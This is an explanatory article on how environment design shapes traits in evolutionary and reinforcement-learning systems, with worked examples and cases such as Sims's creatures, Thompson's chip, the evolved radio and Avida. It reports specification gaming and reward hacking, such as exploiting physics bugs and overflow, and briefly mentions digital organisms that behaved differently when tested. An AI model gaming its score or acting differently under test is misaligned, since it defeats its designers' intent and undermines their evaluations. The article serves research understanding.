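# How the design of simulated training environments shapes which traits evolve

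## How selection works in an artificial world

A simulated training environment is an artificial world on a computer in which researchers evolve or train programs instead of writing their behaviour by hand. It can be as simple as a grid of 25 squares or as elaborate as simulated water with jointed creatures swimming in it. For a language model, it may be a set of coding exercises with an automatic marker. The environment is everything outside the agent that training leaves fixed: the rules and contents of the world, the tasks, and the measure of success. A trait is any heritable or learned feature whose frequency can change under selection, such as a body shape, a strategy or a tendency to cheat.

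The traits that spread are those that raise the score in the simulated world as built, which may not be the traits its builder hoped for. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collect many first-hand cases in which the results surprised researchers.

Most of this work uses either evolutionary algorithms, which work like breeding, or reinforcement learning, which works like an animal learning by trial and error.

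### An evolutionary run

*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, contains an example small enough to follow by hand. The world is a five-by-five grid, and each square has a payoff between −5 and 4. An agent starts in the top left corner, can move only right or down, and collects the payoff of every square it visits until it steps off the edge. The best possible total is 17.

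A policy is the agent's complete rule of behaviour, here a direction for each of the 25 squares. The computer stores it as a string of 25 letters, each R or D, and treats the string as a chromosome. A run begins with a varied population of these strings, usually 100 to 1,000. The computer walks an agent through the grid under each policy and adds up the payoffs. The total is the policy's fitness, and the rule for calculating it is the fitness function.

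The computer then picks parents by lottery, with each policy's chance equal to its share of the population's total fitness. In a sample population of five, with scores of 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, the average is 12.2, so the policy that scored 17 can expect about 1.4 copies and the policy that scored 8 about 0.7. The computer varies these copies through crossover, which joins the front of one string to the back of another, and mutation, which changes an occasional letter. The new strings replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats until a policy is good enough or time runs out.

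This loop selects whole policies, not individual moves. The policy that scored 17 passes through nine squares, and when it is copied, the 16 letters it didn't use are copied along with the nine that earned the score. A harmful letter can therefore become common, as long as no trial reaches the square where it would cause harm.

### A reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning usually changes a single policy while the agent is acting. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely.

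In Q-learning, a standard version of the method, the algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every pair of square and move. Each entry estimates the total payoff still to come after that move, counting the square the agent is standing on. After every move the algorithm corrects the entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff + best estimate at the next square − old estimate)

Here α, the step size, sets how far one experience can shift the estimate. Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is one half. The agent stands on the middle square of the grid, which is worth 4, and moves down. The entry for "down" rises from 0 to 2. The square below is also worth 4, and its entry rises to 2 when the agent leaves it, so on the next pass the middle square's entry for "down" rises to 4. After many passes, the middle square's entries settle at 12 for "down" and 11 for "right".

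That one-point gap accounts for the whole difference in score between the two best policies in the sample population. Both follow the same route to the middle square, where the policy that scored 17 goes down and the one that scored 16 goes right. The evolutionary run uses only the fact that one string scored slightly higher than another, while Q-learning identifies the decision that caused the difference.

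Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in *Evolutionary Algorithms* that judging whole policies wastes experience. They describe a very small game with 250 states and about 10^150 possible policies, more than there are particles in the universe. They acknowledge that evolutionary algorithms sometimes find creative solutions that other methods miss. Large modern systems use a neural network instead of a table. The same weights serve many situations, so an update after one experience also changes behaviour in others.

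Both methods can select only among variants that occur. If no string in the population has a D at a given square, and mutation never puts one there, no fitness function can make D common at that square. In Q-learning, a move keeps its starting estimate until the agent tries it, so agents make some of their moves at random during training.

### What the designer fixes

Before a run starts, the designer chooses the score, the world's rules and contents, the range of possible variation, and the testing conditions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use "task specification" broadly to cover the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. Keeping the parts separate is useful because an experimenter can change one while holding the others constant to find out which produced a trait.

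The score is the most visible of the four. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before a fall. Some runs have no written score. Lehman and colleagues explain that in these runs, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves persist. Fitness then follows from the rules of the world, so changing the supply of memory also changes what counts as fit.

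Taylor (2014) stresses in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that the builder of a virtual world must choose all its rules, including the physics and chemistry that a biologist can take as given. Taylor gives the example of several well-known systems in which a program can build its offspring without gathering any material. No organism in such a world needs to take another apart for its components, so food chains cannot arise, and the pressure to evolve weapons and defences is weak or absent.

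The range of variation depends on how the designer encodes a candidate. The strings in the grid example have no letter for "left", and evolution cannot add one. Taylor finds the same limit in Echo, an ecological model by the computer scientist John Holland. Its agents can fight, defend themselves, trade and mate, but they cannot evolve any other action. Moriarty and colleagues call the encoding the most critical choice the user of an evolutionary algorithm makes.

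The conditions of testing, including how long a trial lasts, where it starts and what the agent meets in it, can matter a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that varied the length of trials. An agent in a grid world gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Keeping the rewards and rules the same throughout, the researchers trained one agent on trials of 25 steps and another on trials of 200, then ran both for 200 steps. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on short trials had rarely encountered a world without them. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A third agent, trained on trials of 100 steps, behaved almost exactly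 like the one trained on 200.

### How fast a trait spreads

Let p be the share of a population that carries a trait, w the average fitness of the carriers, and w̄ the average fitness of everybody. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p · w / w̄

Under the definition of fitness in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012), if offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the trait's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. Suppose 10% of a population carries the trait, with fitness 1.2, and everyone else has fitness 1.0. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02, so the trait's share rises to 0.12 / 1.02, or about 11.8%.

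When 10% of a population carries a trait that raises fitness from 1 to 1.2, the trait's share rises to about 11.8% in one generation. If the fitnesses stay the same, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a fifth every generation, and carriers become a majority in the thirteenth. If the designer instead changes the score so that the trait lowers fitness to 0.8, its share falls from 10% to about 8.2% in one generation.

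The share rule leaves out imperfect copying. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a more general equation around 1970, and he meant it for selection of every kind, not only the genetic kind:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In this equation, z is any measurable feature of a parent, z̄ is its population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between generations. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much fitness and the feature vary together. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it the selection term. The transmission term, E(w Δz), averages the difference in z between parents and their offspring, weighting each parent by its fitness.

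We can compare the two formulas by setting z to 1 for each carrier and 0 for each non-carrier. The average of z is then the carriers' share. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) describes this scoring as a common application. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages, which is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. With perfect copying the transmission term is zero, so the carriers' share rises by 0.018 / 1.02 = 0.0176, from 10% to about 11.8%, as before.

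Suppose instead that the designer sets a mutation rate that removes the trait from 5% of the carriers' offspring. The transmission term becomes 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.05) = −0.006, and the share reaches only 11.2%. If the rate is high enough to remove the trait from 15%, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 10%, although selection favours the trait as strongly as before.

Gardner argues that the Price equation is mainly a definition of selection in general, which no model of a particular case can provide, rather than a forecasting tool. Critics have called it empty because it is true by definition and predicts nothing until somebody supplies the fitnesses. The definition is useful for artificial worlds because it makes selection depend on the association between a feature and fitness, not on the designer's purpose. A designer who writes the fitness function still does not know which features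 will be associated with high fitness, and those may include features nobody thought to measure.

The same mathematics extends to reinforcement learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives from the Price equation a general form for one step of change:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits of a population or the parameters of a single program, f for the slope of performance with respect to them, b for influences such as momentum, and ξ for noise. In an evolving population, M contains the variances and covariances of the traits. If a trait does not vary, its entries in M are zero, so selection cannot change it, however steep the slope. As the population narrows towards a single set of parameters, the slopes become the gradients used in machine learning, and other measures of curvature replace M. Like the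 equation it derives from, this law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it does not imply that evolution and machine learning will find the same solutions.

### When the score and the purpose part company

Suppose a designer wants simulated gardeners that keep a bed of vegetables healthy. Checking each plant takes too long, so the fitness function counts the green squares in an overhead picture. The count is a proxy objective, a measurable score used in place of what the designer wants. Researchers can study the gap between the proxy and the intended goal by measuring both. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built test worlds in which the agent learns from a reward, while a performance function that the agent cannot see records whether it behaved as intended.

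Suppose some gardeners let weeds cover the bare soil. The picture gets greener, but the vegetables starve. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". If a tenth of the gardeners grow weeds and have a fitness of 1.2, against 1.0 for the rest, weed-growing spreads exactly as the trait in the worked example did. In reinforcement learning, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking, as in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general danger: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

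Krakovna and colleagues consider it good news when an agent finds an unforeseen way to score well, if the aim is to test a learning algorithm. If the aim is to get the intended task done, it is a problem, and one that grows as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The researchers also concede that no objective line separates an exploit from a welcome invention.

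A correct score does not remove the problem. A designer might reward the true health of every plant, and train one gardener by reinforcement learning in beds where each dry plant happens to stand beside a blue label. The gardener earns full reward by watering at the blue labels. In a new bed where the labels are placed at random, it still waters skilfully at the labels, and the dry plants die. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, even though the specification was correct and the system keeps its skills. Their shield-collecting agent is a real example. The definition concerns only behaviour, and does not require that the system represent a goal internally or desire anything.

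In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) suggest why training would settle on the label even though the plant was visible. They expect an agent to learn a substitute goal instead of the real one when the substitute is easier to learn or brings success more often along the way. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

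A designer can catch the weed-growers during training by inspecting the vegetables. The label-follower would pass that inspection because every plant in its training beds is healthy. The designer would catch it only by testing it in a bed where the labels had been moved.

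## Simulated creatures and evolved circuits that exploited their tests

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, published a system that evolved animals built of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for two-dimensional stick figures whose bodies they had designed. In Sims's system the body evolved together with its controller, so Sims didn't have to choose how many limbs a creature had or how they bent. Sims still chose the encoding, the physics, the score and the conditions of the trial, and each of these choices shaped the creatures.

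### How the creatures grew, moved and scored

Each creature grows from a genotype, the coded description that the program copies and mutates. Sims's genotype is a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. A node describes one rigid block's dimensions, the kind of joint that connects it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. An arrow specifies where the next block attaches, at what angle and scale, and whether it is a mirror image. The computer starts at a root node and follows the arrows, adding a block at each step. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node can produce a pair of matching limbs. A mutation to that node can therefore lengthen both limbs.

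Each node also contains a smaller graph, the control circuit for that block. Its sensors can measure joint angles, contact with other surfaces and the direction of a light. Its "neurons" perform operations such as adding, comparing or generating a wave, and its outputs apply muscle forces to the joint. When the computer builds a block several times, it copies the circuit too, so each flipper has its own circuit for paddling.

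A typical population had 300 creatures, and the program tested each one for about ten simulated seconds. It kept the best fifth and replaced the rest with the survivors' offspring, with fitter survivors producing more. It made 40% of the offspring by mutating a single parent, 30% by crossover, and 30% by grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

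For swimming, Sims turned gravity off, added drag on moving surfaces, and scored speed. The score used the greatest distance of the creature's centre of mass from its starting point, so swimming in circles scored poorly. The last part of the trial counted for more, so one good push at the start was not enough. For walking, he used gravity and flat ground with friction, and scored horizontal speed. For jumping, he usually scored the greatest height reached by the lowest part of the body.

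The swimming runs produced paddlers, tail-waggers and long jointed snakes that moved in waves. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms or hopped, and others rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Creatures within one run usually came to resemble each other, but separate runs with the same score often produced quite different bodies, so the score alone did not determine which traits evolved. The medium also affected how creatures moved. When Sims put an evolved water snake on land and continued the run, its descendants crawled.

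### Speed from falling and from faulty physics

These results came after repairs. Lehman and colleagues, with Sims as a co-author, report that in the first walking runs the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. The score was average speed over the ground, and falling produces some. A rigid column that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. A column 20 units tall therefore covers 10 units in a ten-second trial, an average of one unit per second, with no controller. Doubling the height doubles the score. Some creatures added a somersault and travelled further.

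Sims kept the walking score but changed the start of the trial. The simulator first ran each creature with its muscles switched off and the ground frictionless until its centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tower-shaped creature collapsed before scoring began.

The same problem came up in contests where two creatures competed for a cube placed between them, since a tall body could win by falling on it. Sims again let the bodies settle first, and also made each creature start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures began farther back. This discouraged falling, but some successful creatures still reached the cube by toppling forward with an arm out. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles later saw such fixes as making the designer's intentions explicit.

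Other creatures got their speed from errors in the physics. A simulator advances the world in small time steps, and Sims's first version used the Euler method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. This works well enough for slow movements, but errors accumulate with fast ones. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly and turn the accumulated error into propulsion. In the jumping runs, creatures triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking two of their own corners together, and the fault threw them into the air. Sims fixed both problems. The published system uses an integration method that estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step's length. Sims warned that creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

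Video as well as memory supports these stories. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the evolved animals and includes a reel of "bloopers" in which they cheat.

Later builders had similar problems. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a survey of attempts to reproduce Sims's results on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. Another case, in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, comes from Nick Cheney's work on soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps when a body had fewer cells. In one long step, the bottom of a small body could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision, and the program then pushed it out with a force that required no energy from the robot. This time-saving measure therefore favored bodies with only a few cells, which evolved to vibrate their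 way across the floor instead of walking. Cheney's team had to increase the damping at the ground, raise the minimum body size and change the calculation of the time step.

### Two attempts to score a jump

Peter Krcah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, bred jumping creatures on a different simulation platform. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the trial. Most of the resulting creatures were around 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, a run produced a tall, motionless tower instead, which scored well without jumping because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

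Krcah designed the second score to stop rewarding motionless towers. It recorded the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a tower that stayed still scored nothing. In the new runs, some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its bottom block off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the bottom block high into the air.

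The repaired score closed the first loophole, but it was tied to one particular block as "the lowest", and that block need not stay lowest. Sims's jumping score, if it takes whichever part is lowest at each moment, would have given the pole little credit, because the head was near the floor by the time the foot was high. Sims's jumping runs still had the collision bug, so the better formula did not protect them from a fault elsewhere in the environment.

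Another of Krcah's results shows the effect of the encoding rather than the score. Some swimming creatures had a small, carefully placed fin that did nothing useful. Krcah traced one back to a large block that an early ancestor had acquired at random. Mutations could shrink or move a block but never remove it. When the block began to hamper swimming, successive mutations reduced it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

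### What a collection of anecdotes can establish

Most of these cases would have been shared only by word of mouth, because researchers fixed the bug, reran the experiment and published the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues asked for such stories on digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers and made the contributors co-authors. The paper appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its cases range from a flaw in a simulated aircraft brake to digital organisms that behaved differently when they were being tested.

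A high score in a simulation may not mean that a solution works. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier while keeping mechanical stress low. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

First-hand accounts like this are good evidence that such things happen, and often of how they happen, but poor evidence of their frequency. The call asked for surprises, so researchers whose runs behaved as expected had nothing to send, and nobody counted those runs. Lehman and colleagues judge that a mismatch between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field, but they base this on experience and suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often surprises occur.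 Published papers, on the other hand, usually leave out failed attempts, so the literature makes these problems look rarer than they are.

Whether a result is surprising also depends on what the experimenter expected, and in hindsight the result looks obvious to everyone else. This matters less for explaining which traits spread, because Sims's falling towers gained fitness from their height whether or not he should have predicted them.

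Another weakness is that stories become more dramatic as people retell them. The best-known example is about an electronic chip, which readers can check against the original paper.

### A circuit fitted to one piece of silicon

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes evolving a circuit on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. The computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip and measured what it did, so no candidate could benefit from a bug in a physics engine.

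The circuit had to tell two tones apart by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other as the input alternated between square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson limited it to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array of cells and gave it no clock or external component for timing the waves. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task impossible.

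A genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set the function and wiring of the 100 cells. For each of the 50 candidates in a generation, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, whichever way round. The constants k₁ and k₂ were nearly equal, and Thompson had a reason for not simply setting both to 1. A circuit that merely copied its input to its output would then have earned a small score from quirks in the measurement, and the population got stuck on such circuits. Thompson chose the constants to give them zero. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had failed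 because it gave no credit for small improvements.

The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would design around such effects, but they were present in every trial, so evolution could favour circuits that benefited from them.

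This circuit did discriminate the tones, so it did not game its score. But its test environment included the laboratory's temperature and the silicon's electrical properties, and selection had never required it to work under other conditions. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones became unsteady.

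Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of the particular chip, which is a stronger claim than Thompson's test supports. Thompson suspected the same thing, but moved the final population only to a different region of the same chip, not to a second chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. So the circuit depended somewhat on its location, and further evolution quickly adapted it to a new one. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

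### The oscillator that picked up radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, reports a case in which both the score and the surroundings caused problems. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, using ten transistors and no capacitors. The transistors were on a board of programmable switches, and a computer tested each arrangement in hardware.

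A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, and in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation there was nothing for selection to work on. Layzell therefore added credit for the strength of the output, even when the output was only noise. This was a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a hard task easier to learn. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

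fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − | f_target − f |)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_target the desired 25 kHz, and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency favours a steady wave. At 60 Hz and below, a circuit earned only a, which kept the hum of the mains from counting as oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with outputs within 1% of the target. But some circuits reached high fitness without oscillating stably. They were amplifying a signal that seems to have been radio emission from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory. The equipment sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the signal looked steady over that time. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high electrical resistance that a sensitive receiver needs. Layzell had excluded mains hum,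 the one obvious source of outside interference.

Several of the other circuits had dependencies nearly as odd. Some used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to earth, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in these circuits with nominally identical ones shifted the output frequency by as much as 30%, which is direct evidence of the dependence on individual components that Thompson could only suspect.

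Bird and Layzell see the receiver as an achievement, a new sense organ that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced it, because the programmer must specify in advance how each outside influence affects each component, and will include only those that seem relevant. A programmer simulating an oscillator would not have thought to include nearby computers. Simulations of Layzell's circuits that included all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

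### Jakobi's remedy: vary what should not matter

Evolving robots in the physical world avoids that difficulty but is slow. Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, cites a small robot that took 65 hours to evolve the ability to avoid collisions, over just 100 generations. Simulation is faster, but controllers evolved in it often fail on the real robot, a loss of performance called the reality gap. Researchers usually responded by making the simulation as accurate as possible, which becomes slow and laborious as the task grows.

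Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a controller needs only an adequate copy of the features it uses, rather than an accurate copy of the world. The designer therefore models a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the task. The rest of the simulation is needed only to make the virtual world complete, and the designer varies it at random from one trial to the next. The designer also varies the modelled features slightly, by about as much as the model might be wrong.

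Jakobi tried this with a Khepera, a wheeled robot under 6 cm across. The robot drove down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards the same side at the junction. The simulation used two straight corridors instead of a T-maze. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of the second. The robot then faced a wall with open space on either side, as it would at a real junction, but behind it was a solid wall where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest.

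Between trials, the simulation also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit section, the drift of the wheels and the range of the distance sensors. The whole program was about 300 lines of code. A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials, where each score was the distance travelled plus a bonus of 100 for the correct turn.

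If the first corridor had always been 50 cm long, a controller that drove for a fixed time and then turned would have scored as well as one that turned on sensing the wall ahead, and selection would not have favored either. Jakobi varied the length from 40 to 60 cm. A controller that relied on timing would then turn too early in some trials and too late in others, so its average score would fall and timing would become negatively associated with fitness. Varying the length selects against this strategy even if the designer never anticipated it.

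The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues added extra noise throughout every trial. Because the noise was always there, controllers could evolve to rely on it like any other dependable feature of the environment. Those that did failed badly on the real robot.

Evolving the controllers for about 1,000 generations took four hours in simulation and would have taken 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then loaded one of them onto a Khepera and ran it 60 times in real mazes of three widths. It turned the right way every time, even in the narrowest maze, which was 11 cm wide, though no simulated corridor had been narrower than 13 cm. This is strong evidence about that controller but weaker evidence for the method, because Jakobi tested only one network and did not compare the simulation with a version that left out the variation. A second experiment,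 in which a different robot learned to steer towards a triangle and away from a square, also transferred well.

The Lehman collection includes a smaller example of the same repair. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks that did best ignored the objects. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what it had just done. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

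Ellefsen's team found the pattern only after it had spoiled an experiment, whereas Jakobi's method requires the designer to find such patterns beforehand. Jakobi calls this the most difficult part, because many of them are accidents of programming. For instance, if a real sensor returns readings between 0 and 13, the programmer has to generate those readings in some particular way. If that way doesn't match reality, it is an artefact that a controller could come to rely on. The designer must also know which interactions are enough for the task, and roughly how inaccurate the model of them is. The simulation needs enough variation to keep controllers from depending on things that are absent from the real world, but not so much that no reliable controller evolves.

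Jakobi accepts that the method limits what can evolve. A controller restricted to features the designer has listed cannot use one the designer never thought of, so neither Thompson's circuit nor the radio could have evolved this way. Varying the simulation also does not fix a score that rewards the wrong behavior. Krcah could have randomized the friction, gravity and starting posture from trial to trial, and a pole that reliably turned over would still have received a top score for jumping.

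## Digital organisms in Avida: stepwise rewards and behaviour that changed under test

In the experiments of Sims, Thompson and Jakobi, the computer scored each candidate and copied the ones that did well. In Tierra, a simulated computer described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), small programs instead reproduced by copying themselves into memory. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, gave these programs no task and wrote no fitness function. He expected them to find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would have thought to score. Avida, which followed in 1993, kept the self-copying programs but restored rewards chosen by the designer.

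### Tierra, a world with no assigned task

Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray placed a single hand-written program in it, the ancestor, 80 instructions long. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a free block of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own simulated processor, and Tierra runs all the programs in short turns. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs whose instructions keep failing are deleted sooner. Mutations come from occasional flipped bits, most of them during copying.

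Two decisions about the programming language mattered a great deal. A Tierran program jumps by searching the memory around it for a short pattern of marker instructions, rather than by going to a numbered address. Tierra also lets a program read and execute its neighbours' code but not write over it.

The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so one flipped bit turns the first marker into the second. A program with that mutation finds an end marker too early, measures its length as 45 instructions, and produces an offspring of that length without the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but if a full-length program is within searching distance, it finds and runs that program's copying routine. This makes it a parasite, and it competes strongly with its host because it has less to copy. Parasites usually appeared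 within the first few million instructions of a run.

Programs 79 instructions long then evolved with some resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get round it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, its processor was left with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so from then on it copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. In the uniform populations that remained, some programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and cheaters just 27 instructions long invaded by getting between them.

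Ray had planned none of this. Taylor points out that programs in Tierra could evolve only the interactions its language allowed, which were searching a neighbour's code, reading it and executing it. If Tierra had stopped programs from executing a neighbour's code, as it stopped them from writing to it, the 45-instruction program could not have copied itself.

The rule for sharing out processor time also affected which program lengths selection favoured, even without a fitness function. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray explains that turns of equal length favour short programs, which have less to copy. Ray could instead make turns proportional to program size, which made selection neutral on length, or make them increase faster than size, which favoured long programs. In one run where turns increased faster than size, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

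The longest runs were size-neutral. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated them for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, in one case 1.44 billion, and then gave way quite suddenly to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. These larger programs went through calm and chaotic periods, but Ray never saw markedly smaller or larger programs replace them. According to Taylor, who cites this work and a later email from Ray, every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants had no effect on fitness.

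### Avida's bonuses for logic

Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami modelled Avida on Tierra. Its programs copy themselves and compete for processor time, and they can earn extra time by solving problems that the experimenter sets. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how mutation and selection can produce something like an eye, which needs many parts working together. Darwin had recognised that this was difficult to explain. In place of the eye they used a logic function called EQU, short for "equals".

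The ancestor in these experiments had 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. Each run began with 3,600 identical ancestors, which filled the grid. Each new program was placed at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight surrounding cells, replacing any program already there. The team set mutation rates that produced about 0.225 mutations on average each time the ancestor was copied. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

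Programs could read in strings of 32 ones and zeros and write strings out. If an output string was the correct answer to one of nine logic functions, in all 32 positions, the program ran faster from then on. A program could collect each bonus only once in its life. Of the 26 instructions in the language, only one performed any logic. This was nand, which compares two strings and gives 0 wherever both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. The more nand operations a function needed, the larger its bonus:

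| Function | Correct output has a 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

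The bonuses multiply together, so a program that performed all nine functions would run about 33.5 million times as fast as one that performed none. A program's expected rate of reproduction was

fitness = (program length / processor steps needed to reproduce) × (product of its bonuses)

The length is in the formula because Avida gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, much as Ray's size-neutral setting did.

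A short example shows why EQU is hard, and also how the other bonuses help. Take two strings of four digits, X = 1100 and Y = 1010. They agree in the first and last positions, so the correct answer is 1001. Five nand operations produce it:

1. X nand Y = 0111
2. X nand the result of step 1 = 1011
3. Y nand the result of step 1 = 1101
4. the result of step 2 nand the result of step 3 = 0110
5. the result of step 4 nand itself = 1001

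Step 1 is the NAND function, steps 2 and 3 are both OR_N, and step 4 is XOR. Every intermediate result on this route is therefore the correct output of a function that has its own bonus. A lineage that evolved to output these results in order would earn a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, before it produced EQU.

A working program also needs instructions to read the strings, move them and write out the answer. The shortest EQU program the team could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself. The chance of mutation alone producing that program is about one in a thousand trillion trillion, according to the science magazine Discover (2005). Other programs can also perform EQU, so the chance of getting at least one of them is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

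### The route to EQU

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that could earn all nine bonuses. Avida records every birth and mutation, so Lenski and colleagues could trace an unbroken line of descent from the ancestor. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

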